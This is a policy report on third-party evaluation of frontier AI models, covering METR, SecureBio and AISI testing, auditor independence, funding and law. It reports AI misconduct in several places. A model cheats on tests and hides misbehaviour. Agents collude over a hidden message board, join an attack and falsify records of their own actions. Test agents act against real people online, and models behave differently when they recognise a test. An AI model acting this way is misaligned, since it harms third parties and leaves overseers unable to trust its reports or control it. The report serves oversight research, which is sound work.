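For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a version with no refusal training. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a task that tests whether a model can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The version intended for launch refused, so a tester with only that version would have learned nothing about whether the model could do the task. The version without refusal training set a record on it, although its method would be inconvenient in practice.

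SecureBio confirmed one part of OpenAI's account, its placement of GPT-5.6 Sol in the "High" category for biological capability. The model beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

SecureBio reported less favourable results on safeguards than OpenAI did. After the model's limited release in June, it refused 66% of SecureBio's high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases in its own test set. The two organisations used different prompts and may differ on which questions count as risky rather than useful. OpenAI may also have changed the safeguards before it published its card on 9 July. The gap therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on that figure alone.

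### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's full reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR still couldn't produce a reliable figure, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

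The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. NIST, the US standards agency, offers a good reason for this: if a model uses an unintended solution, the test isn't measuring what its designer intended, regardless of what the model understood about the rules. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could on many of the problems in Cursor's audit, so the 11.3 hours could be too low.

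METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's scale for AI self-improvement. This is consistent with OpenAI's stronger claim that the model was below the lower "High" threshold. METR's conclusion is not fully independent, however, because it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR observed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and found this partly reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report these faults, OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in observed misbehaviour is hard to interpret because the observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the share that monitors catch, and either could have fallen. To find out which, an outsider would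 need access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal test before release doesn't provide.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR got closer to such access when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, either reading them themselves or having AI agents read them.

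They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. Some had also experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

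The visit was originally planned to last two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could show how the attackers behaved but not how common it was for agents to join them, because it would seldom include agents that stayed out. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some from the earlier set. METR could then estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents on the board as the attack began had quickly joined in.

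METR also checked whether the new set was reasonably complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the set for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, so it was valuable for METR to check them against messages it had picked itself.

The investigation had serious limits. Its agreed period ended on 13 July, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. METR's investigators had transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but they could not search the training data of the models involved or run those models, including the unreleased one behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the unreleased model either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent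 root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to do both.

There was so much text that METR also had to rely on AI agents to read much of it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR says it can't rule out that its own agents deliberately misled it. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would presumably have had to let METR send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

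OpenAI published its own report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen that report in advance and did not check its claims. METR's investigation therefore gives the public a second account of the agents' behaviour, but not an audit of OpenAI's.

### An outside test that went wrong

Outsiders can make the same mistakes as developers. In late July 2026, AISI was testing whether several models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance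 prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see the models' full ability. It had not set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran. It had also misconfigured some of the instructions, which made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules when it was not. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then contained it within about an hour.

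AISI had already had a warning from another test, which it had accidentally made impossible and had published an account of a week before the discovery. In that test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI concedes that it did not revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

The mistakes also limit what the test can show about the models. Nine of the ten runs that went out of bounds involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs. But some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The misconfigured instructions may also have encouraged the behaviour, although it occurred in some runs with correct instructions too. One in five is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. AISI had no stake in the model's success,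 but it still designed the test badly. It published the failure and said it intended to have METR review the incident.

A correct outside result can also soon go out of date, because it may be accurate only for the version tested. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplied before the model's release. AISI later received a newer version, which did better on cyber tests and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

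### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Models increasingly detect signs of a test, such as a made-up company or an opportunity to misbehave that seems too convenient, and may then behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have shown a low rate of deception because it detected that it was being tested.

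Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it thinks a situation is real and in 0.5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%

The true rate in use is more than three times the 1.4% measured in tests. More tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to the true rate. An outsider whose tests are equally easy to recognise will get about the same figure as the developer, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

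Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI doesn't know how far its agents understood they were dealing with real people. If the agents believed the whole internet was part of the test, they may have done things they would not do in ordinary work.

Reasoning records help somewhat. In the example, a tester with access to them could recover the 5% by setting aside every run in which the model mentioned a test, but only if the model always wrote down its suspicions and the remaining tests were otherwise similar.

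Models find it harder to recognise tests made from real use, and developers can make such tests more easily than outsiders, who rarely have users' conversations. OpenAI takes real conversations from users who allow it, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. When it tried the method on an existing model, the predicted rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. An internal beta also involves real tasks, so a developer that monitors it closely may find misbehaviour that formal tests miss. METR cites OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use as a reason for some confidence. SpaceXAI has not said whether it monitored the Grok 4.5 beta in this way.

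### Outside safety tests of Grok

It is unclear from the public record whether an outside body has published safety tests of a 2026 Grok model. In late November, AISI's list of posts included evaluations of named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese developers, but none with a Grok model in its title. This is weak evidence of a gap in outside testing, because AISI may have included Grok in a study of several models or tested it privately, and other organisations may have published their own results.

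The schedule for Grok 4.5 left little time for thorough outside testing before release. Training was still under way ten days before launch, so outside testers could have had the final version for at most about seven working days, compared with the 20 in the EU's Code. They could have started on an earlier version, but those results might not have applied to the final one.

Now that Grok 4.5 is public, anyone can send it harmful requests and count the refusals without SpaceXAI's help, within the limits of an ordinary account. Outsiders would find it much harder to check SpaceXAI's judgement of how much the model knows about dangerous biology, because they would need both a version without safeguards and the unpublished threshold.

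## How outside evaluators depend on developers, and what would reduce it

Outside evaluators of other closed models depend on the developer's help, much as anyone checking SpaceXAI's judgement of Grok 4.5 would. They may also need the developer's money, its consent to publish or its promise not to sue. An affiliate's engineers lack independence because of who employs them, but a separate organisation can also lose its independence through ties like these.

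### Designing a test without controlling the means to run it

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. The researchers examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and judged how independent the African participants were. They could do this fully for eight projects:

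| What African participants controlled | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither design nor infrastructure | A multilingual safety test led by Singapore | None |
| Part of the design | Kenya's work in a test of AI agents | Minimal |
| Design only | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Design and part of the infrastructure | Lelapa AI | Partial |
| Both | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |

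Evaluators who controlled only the design of their tests were never more than partly independent. For example, the African research community that designed the Uhura benchmark used free credits from OpenAI to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and had no documented right to have the credits renewed.

Adan and colleagues point out that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Eight projects are also too few for a statistical result. But the two most independent projects show that control can be inexpensive. Sunbird used about 20 hours of processor time for one study, and SAfriSenti ran on university hardware and rented cloud machines without outside funding. Long tests of the newest AI agents would cost far more.

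To test whether poverty explained the pattern, the researchers also examined three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, most of them in rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the last exercise, but there is no record that it ran any model. There is also no record that Canada, a rich country, ran a model in any of the three exercises, so money can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

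No institute in these exercises had a product to sell, so the study is more informative about the ability to act independently than about commercial pressure. Applied to Grok, its findings imply that an outsider can write an excellent test and still have to run it on SpaceXAI's terms.

### Access that the developer can withdraw

Developers of closed models can end an evaluator's access or offer less of it next time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team had begun work by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team uses company equipment and workspace.

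OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Embedding evaluators addresses a weakness of tests before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is working to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident did begin in an internal test.

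Embedded evaluators still need the developer's consent to work there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. This is a fair description of METR's formal power, although Anthropic would damage its reputation by expelling METR after such a public promise. That risk is less of a deterrent to narrowing access gradually, without anyone outside noticing. Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made some employees more cautious.

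A stronger remedy would impose consequences on developers that refuse access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as auditors in other fields do. Kalkar and colleagues propose binding arbitration for disputes over access. They would also let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a company couldn't pass an evaluation by withholding information.

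Developers object that deeper access makes leaks more likely, and they fear that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026). The fear is reasonable, since someone who works at several laboratories will learn things about each that the others would like to know. Measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

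Both measures would reduce independence somewhat. Brundage and colleagues want test environments where the developer can't observe the tests, because a developer that sees them can prepare for them. A ban on simultaneous work would make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer and would require more experts, who are in short supply.

### Who pays, and who chooses

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and assesses others for free. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts funding that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule necessary but insufficient, because an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring more work.

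Financial auditors reduce this pressure by capping the share of their income that comes from any one client, typically at 10% or 15%. An AI evaluator whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there may be too few frontier developers for this, and suggest that evaluators could take on other kinds of clients or that the cap might need to be higher for AI evaluators.

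The power to choose an evaluator can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it, independently of the others. If a developer hires four and publishes only a favourable report, the chance that it has one to publish is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

If all four must publish, the chance that every report misses the flaw is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The same four tests are nearly worthless if the developer decides which results the public sees. A public register of every evaluation a developer commissions would therefore help, even if the developer still chose the evaluators.

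Charitable funding lets evaluators work without being paid by the developer, but an article in Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and insufficient. The article proposes that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. A pooled fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but developers set up the Forum, so as a group they might still influence which evaluators get work.

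In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a fuller separation for what they call independent verification organisations, which are licensed expert bodies that check AI systems against set requirements. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. Companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, on a scale that reflects the size and difficulty of the work.
2. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed.
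3. A committee without company members selects among the technically adequate bids. The company may object that an evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, but it can't choose a replacement.
4. The fund pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, whatever the findings.
5. A separate oversight body reviews a mixture of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations, and can remove an evaluator's licence.

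Parts of the scheme already exist elsewhere. American public companies pay fees that fund the board overseeing their auditors, and drug companies help pay for the government's review of their trials. The scheme also resembles the reformed pollution audits in Gujarat, including the random checks that probably helped make those audits honest.

The main objection is that most of the necessary institutions don't exist. The fund would need legislation, and its administrator would have so much influence over evaluators' income that they might try to please it instead of the developers. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose independent governance and a yearly public audit for the administrator. Several of them work for evaluation organisations that could gain from such a market, but this doesn't weaken the case against letting companies choose their own evaluators.

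### Short deadlines

An evaluator who depends on the developer for access usually depends on the developer's release date too. At the recent pace of Grok releases, the 20 business days for evaluation in the EU's Code of Practice would take up most of the time between models.

Brundage and colleagues suggest timing audits according to how fast the things being audited change. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or incident as it happened, and monitor the public system automatically. An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed. Auditors would then finish much of the slow work before a new model arrived.

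The usual objection to longer testing is that it delays release, which is a real loss if the product is useful. Giving evaluators earlier access reduces the delay, but results from an unfinished version may not apply to the final one. Continuous monitoring needs more staff and money, and evaluators who work beside a developer's employees for years may become reluctant to embarrass them.

### Review before publication

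Developers have legitimate reasons to read a report before the public does. They can correct mistakes and remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor. But they can also use that access to press for gentler wording.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the company require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. A person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider trade secrets can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk.

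METR staff reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. As a simple safeguard, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one written in anticipation of changes to the report. An appendix describes how the two reviews differ, so readers can check whether the criticism softened.

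METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says publicly that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer it depends on for access. However, one published disagreement can't show how often evaluators hold back, and publishing two versions doesn't help if an evaluator softens the first draft in anticipation.

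SecureBio tells readers whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, giving the public a structured summary, and keeping unresolved disputes visible in the record. The public would still have to trust whoever reads the confidential parts, but the oversight body would read them as well as the developer.

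### Legal exposure

Anyone who tries to break a model's safeguards without an agreement with the developer risks losing their account or facing legal threats. Adan and colleagues cite calls for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from these consequences. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that experts at a workshop also called for legal protection. These protections matter most for evaluators without contracts, who have the fewest ties to the developer and the least money for lawyers.

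The objection to shielding evaluators from lawsuits is that the protection can go too far. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. If a private evaluator with that immunity repeated AISI's July mistakes and caused harm, the victims might have no claim against it. Brundage and colleagues prefer narrower protection that would avoid this gap in liability by covering only evaluators who follow established practice.

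### Moving between laboratories and evaluators

Many people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked, or would like to work, for a company that makes one. They may own its shares or have friends there. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

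Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, public registers of financial ties, and a ban on lead auditors directly holding shares in the company they audit. They concede that strict rules could leave too few qualified people. As a compromise, someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job in an audit led by others. Friendships are harder to regulate than shares, because excluding auditors who know people in the industry would rule out almost everyone competent.

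### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1 in December 2025 as a set of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Under AEF-1, evaluators need open-ended access to query the model, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. They decide the scope and methods and control how they present the results. They disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and their pay can't depend on what they find. No one should evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

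The standard covers a single evaluation and doesn't guarantee access to the next model. Its conditions are also demanding. Adan and colleagues found that none of the eight African evaluations they could assess documented all of them, and they doubt that many academic evaluations elsewhere would do better. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, publishes how it applies each condition, but this account is self-reported.

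The testers in the Grok 4.5 beta worked for companies with a stake in the model, so the beta would hardly have qualified as an AEF-1 evaluation, and it was never presented as one.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

AEF-1 sets a minimum, whereas the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026 describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs are their own loose estimates:

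| Level | Duration and access | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal information | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper model access, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, skilled fraud | About $1 million or more |
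| AAL-3, high | Several years; full model access, training data, authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the audited company.

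The codebase snapshot in Grok 4.5's training data illustrates how the levels differ. An auditor at AAL-1 would take the developer's description of the data largely on trust and would probably miss an undisclosed overlap. An auditor at AAL-2 would see samples of the data. If the snapshot had 500 files and the auditor received a random 1% of all training files, the chance of receiving at least one file from the snapshot would be about 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). That figure would not apply if the developer chose the sample, and the auditor would still need Cursor's code to recognise the match.

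### Applying the standards to an integrated group

None of these proposals was written for a group like Musk's, so some of what follows is inference.

**Affiliates count as first party.** Brundage and colleagues hold that a company's internal audit department isn't independent enough to provide credible assurance, even if it has some freedom from the product teams. Extending this to affiliates is an inference, and it fits SpaceX's engineers and, since August, Cursor's. Tesla's position is less clear, but an audit meant to reassure outsiders should not depend on how Tesla is classified. Tesla's engineers could still supply evidence, which the auditor would treat like any other evidence from the developer's side.

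The same reasoning applies to an auditor's income. An auditor that earned 8% of its revenue from SpaceX and 8% from Tesla would stay under a 15% limit for each company, but 16% of its revenue would come from companies run by one man. Treating the two companies as one client is also an inference.

**Developers would disclose links between data and tests.** AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest, and Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to train on an auditor's tests without consent. We infer that developers should also state beside each score whether an affiliate wrote the test, supplied training data or ran the model. Readers of the Grok 4.6 results would then have known about the snapshot behind Grok 4.5's score. The statement would take one line and reveal no trade secrets.

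**Held-out tests stay outside the whole group.** SecureBio already keeps some tasks secret from everyone. When a developer belongs to an integrated group, the evaluator should also keep those tasks out of the affiliates' products. This recommendation is an inference from Grok Build's uploads, and it also applies to Cursor now that SpaceX owns it.

**The audit includes internal deployment.** Brundage and colleagues recommend this directly, warning that an audit of a well-behaved public product may miss a riskier system inside the company. Extending the recommendation to affiliates such as Tesla is this report's inference. SpaceXAI holds the training records, but Tesla knows what its engineers did with the model and what went wrong. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators often need information from both the developer and the organisation using the system. A contract with SpaceXAI alone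 might not give an auditor the right to see Tesla's records, so Tesla would have to agree too.

A broad definition of "affiliate" could count Google's engineers as part of Musk's group because Alphabet owns SpaceX shares and rents its computers, though few people would see them that way. It is more useful to ask whether someone with an interest in an evaluation's result can direct the testers or reward them for that result.

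### What the law requires of outside evaluation

Current law seldom forces a developer to accept an outside evaluator, and it usually leaves the position of affiliates unclear:

| Rule | Outside evaluation | Could an affiliate count as independent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Expected for the most capable models, with exceptions; signing is voluntary | Very unlikely |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate models or appoint experts | No |
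| California's SB 53 | Large developers disclose their use of third parties | Unclear |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosure | Unclear |
| US framework of June 2026 | Voluntary testing by the government | The government is the tester |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Yearly audit of large developers | Very unlikely |

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code, as xAI did, agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models. An affiliate under common control would hardly qualify as independent or external. A developer may skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce.

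The European Commission, the EU's executive, has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model instead of relying on the developer's goodwill. It can also appoint experts, who must be independent of any AI provider. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, described draft rules that would make clear that this includes the model's weights, the systems that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

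California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and report how much outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an audit, so a developer that used no outsiders could apparently comply by disclosing that. The law doesn't define a third-party evaluator, so a developer could describe an affiliate's engineers as third parties without clearly breaking it, though nothing suggests that SpaceXAI has done so. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the amended act has the same uncertainty.

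The federal framework came from an executive order that called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell whether the government accepts test results from a developer's affiliates. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues regard this voluntary approach as self-regulation.

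Illinois has gone further than the other states. From 2028, large frontier developers must have yearly outside audits of their catastrophic risk assessments. Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. A test of financial independence may suit integrated groups better than one based on common control. Lawyers could argue over whether Musk's shareholding gives him control of Tesla, but Tesla could hardly claim financial independence when it sells to the group and owns SpaceX shares.

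Other American measures concern evaluators rather than developers. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official designation but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut is starting a voluntary pilot with up to five evaluators. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment of very large developers every six months.

### What compulsory audits could get wrong

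Cost is a weak objection to auditing every release for a group of SpaceX's size. At the recent pace of nine or ten Grok releases a year, AAL-1 audits of all of them would cost roughly $3 million to $6 million a year by the estimates above. That is around 1% of what xAI paid Tesla for goods and services in 2025. A small developer would find the same bill much harder to pay, so a uniform requirement could favour large integrated groups. The sliding fees that Kalkar and colleagues propose would reduce this effect.

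A shortage of expertise is harder to fix with money. If a law created demand for audits faster than people could learn to do them, inexperienced firms would fill the gap, and a bad audit can be worse than none if it makes customers less careful. Illinois's start date of 2028 gives the profession some time to grow. Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing evaluators only for the kinds of work they can show they do well.

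Even competent auditors can end up checking only that a procedure was followed. Boeing and its regulator followed the established procedure for the 737 MAX, and a developer could likewise pass every required test while a danger the tests didn't cover went unexamined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change methods and widen the inquiry as they learn more. This freedom makes audits harder to compare and gives a biased auditor more room to skew the results, so Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plan in advance and justify every later change.

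Governments have interests too. The United States relies on SpaceX to launch astronauts and military satellites, which gives its officials a reason to avoid a dispute with the company over its chatbot. A government could also use testing to punish a developer it disliked. Secrecy about the federal framework would make either leniency or retaliation hard to detect. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators might need protection from political change and need not be part of the government.

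Private evaluators also face political suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. Evaluators who share these beliefs can still produce correct findings, but if they all worry about the same dangers, they may overlook others. A public fund would free evaluators from depending on developers but wouldn't make their views more varied, so it would also have to choose evaluators who disagree with one another.
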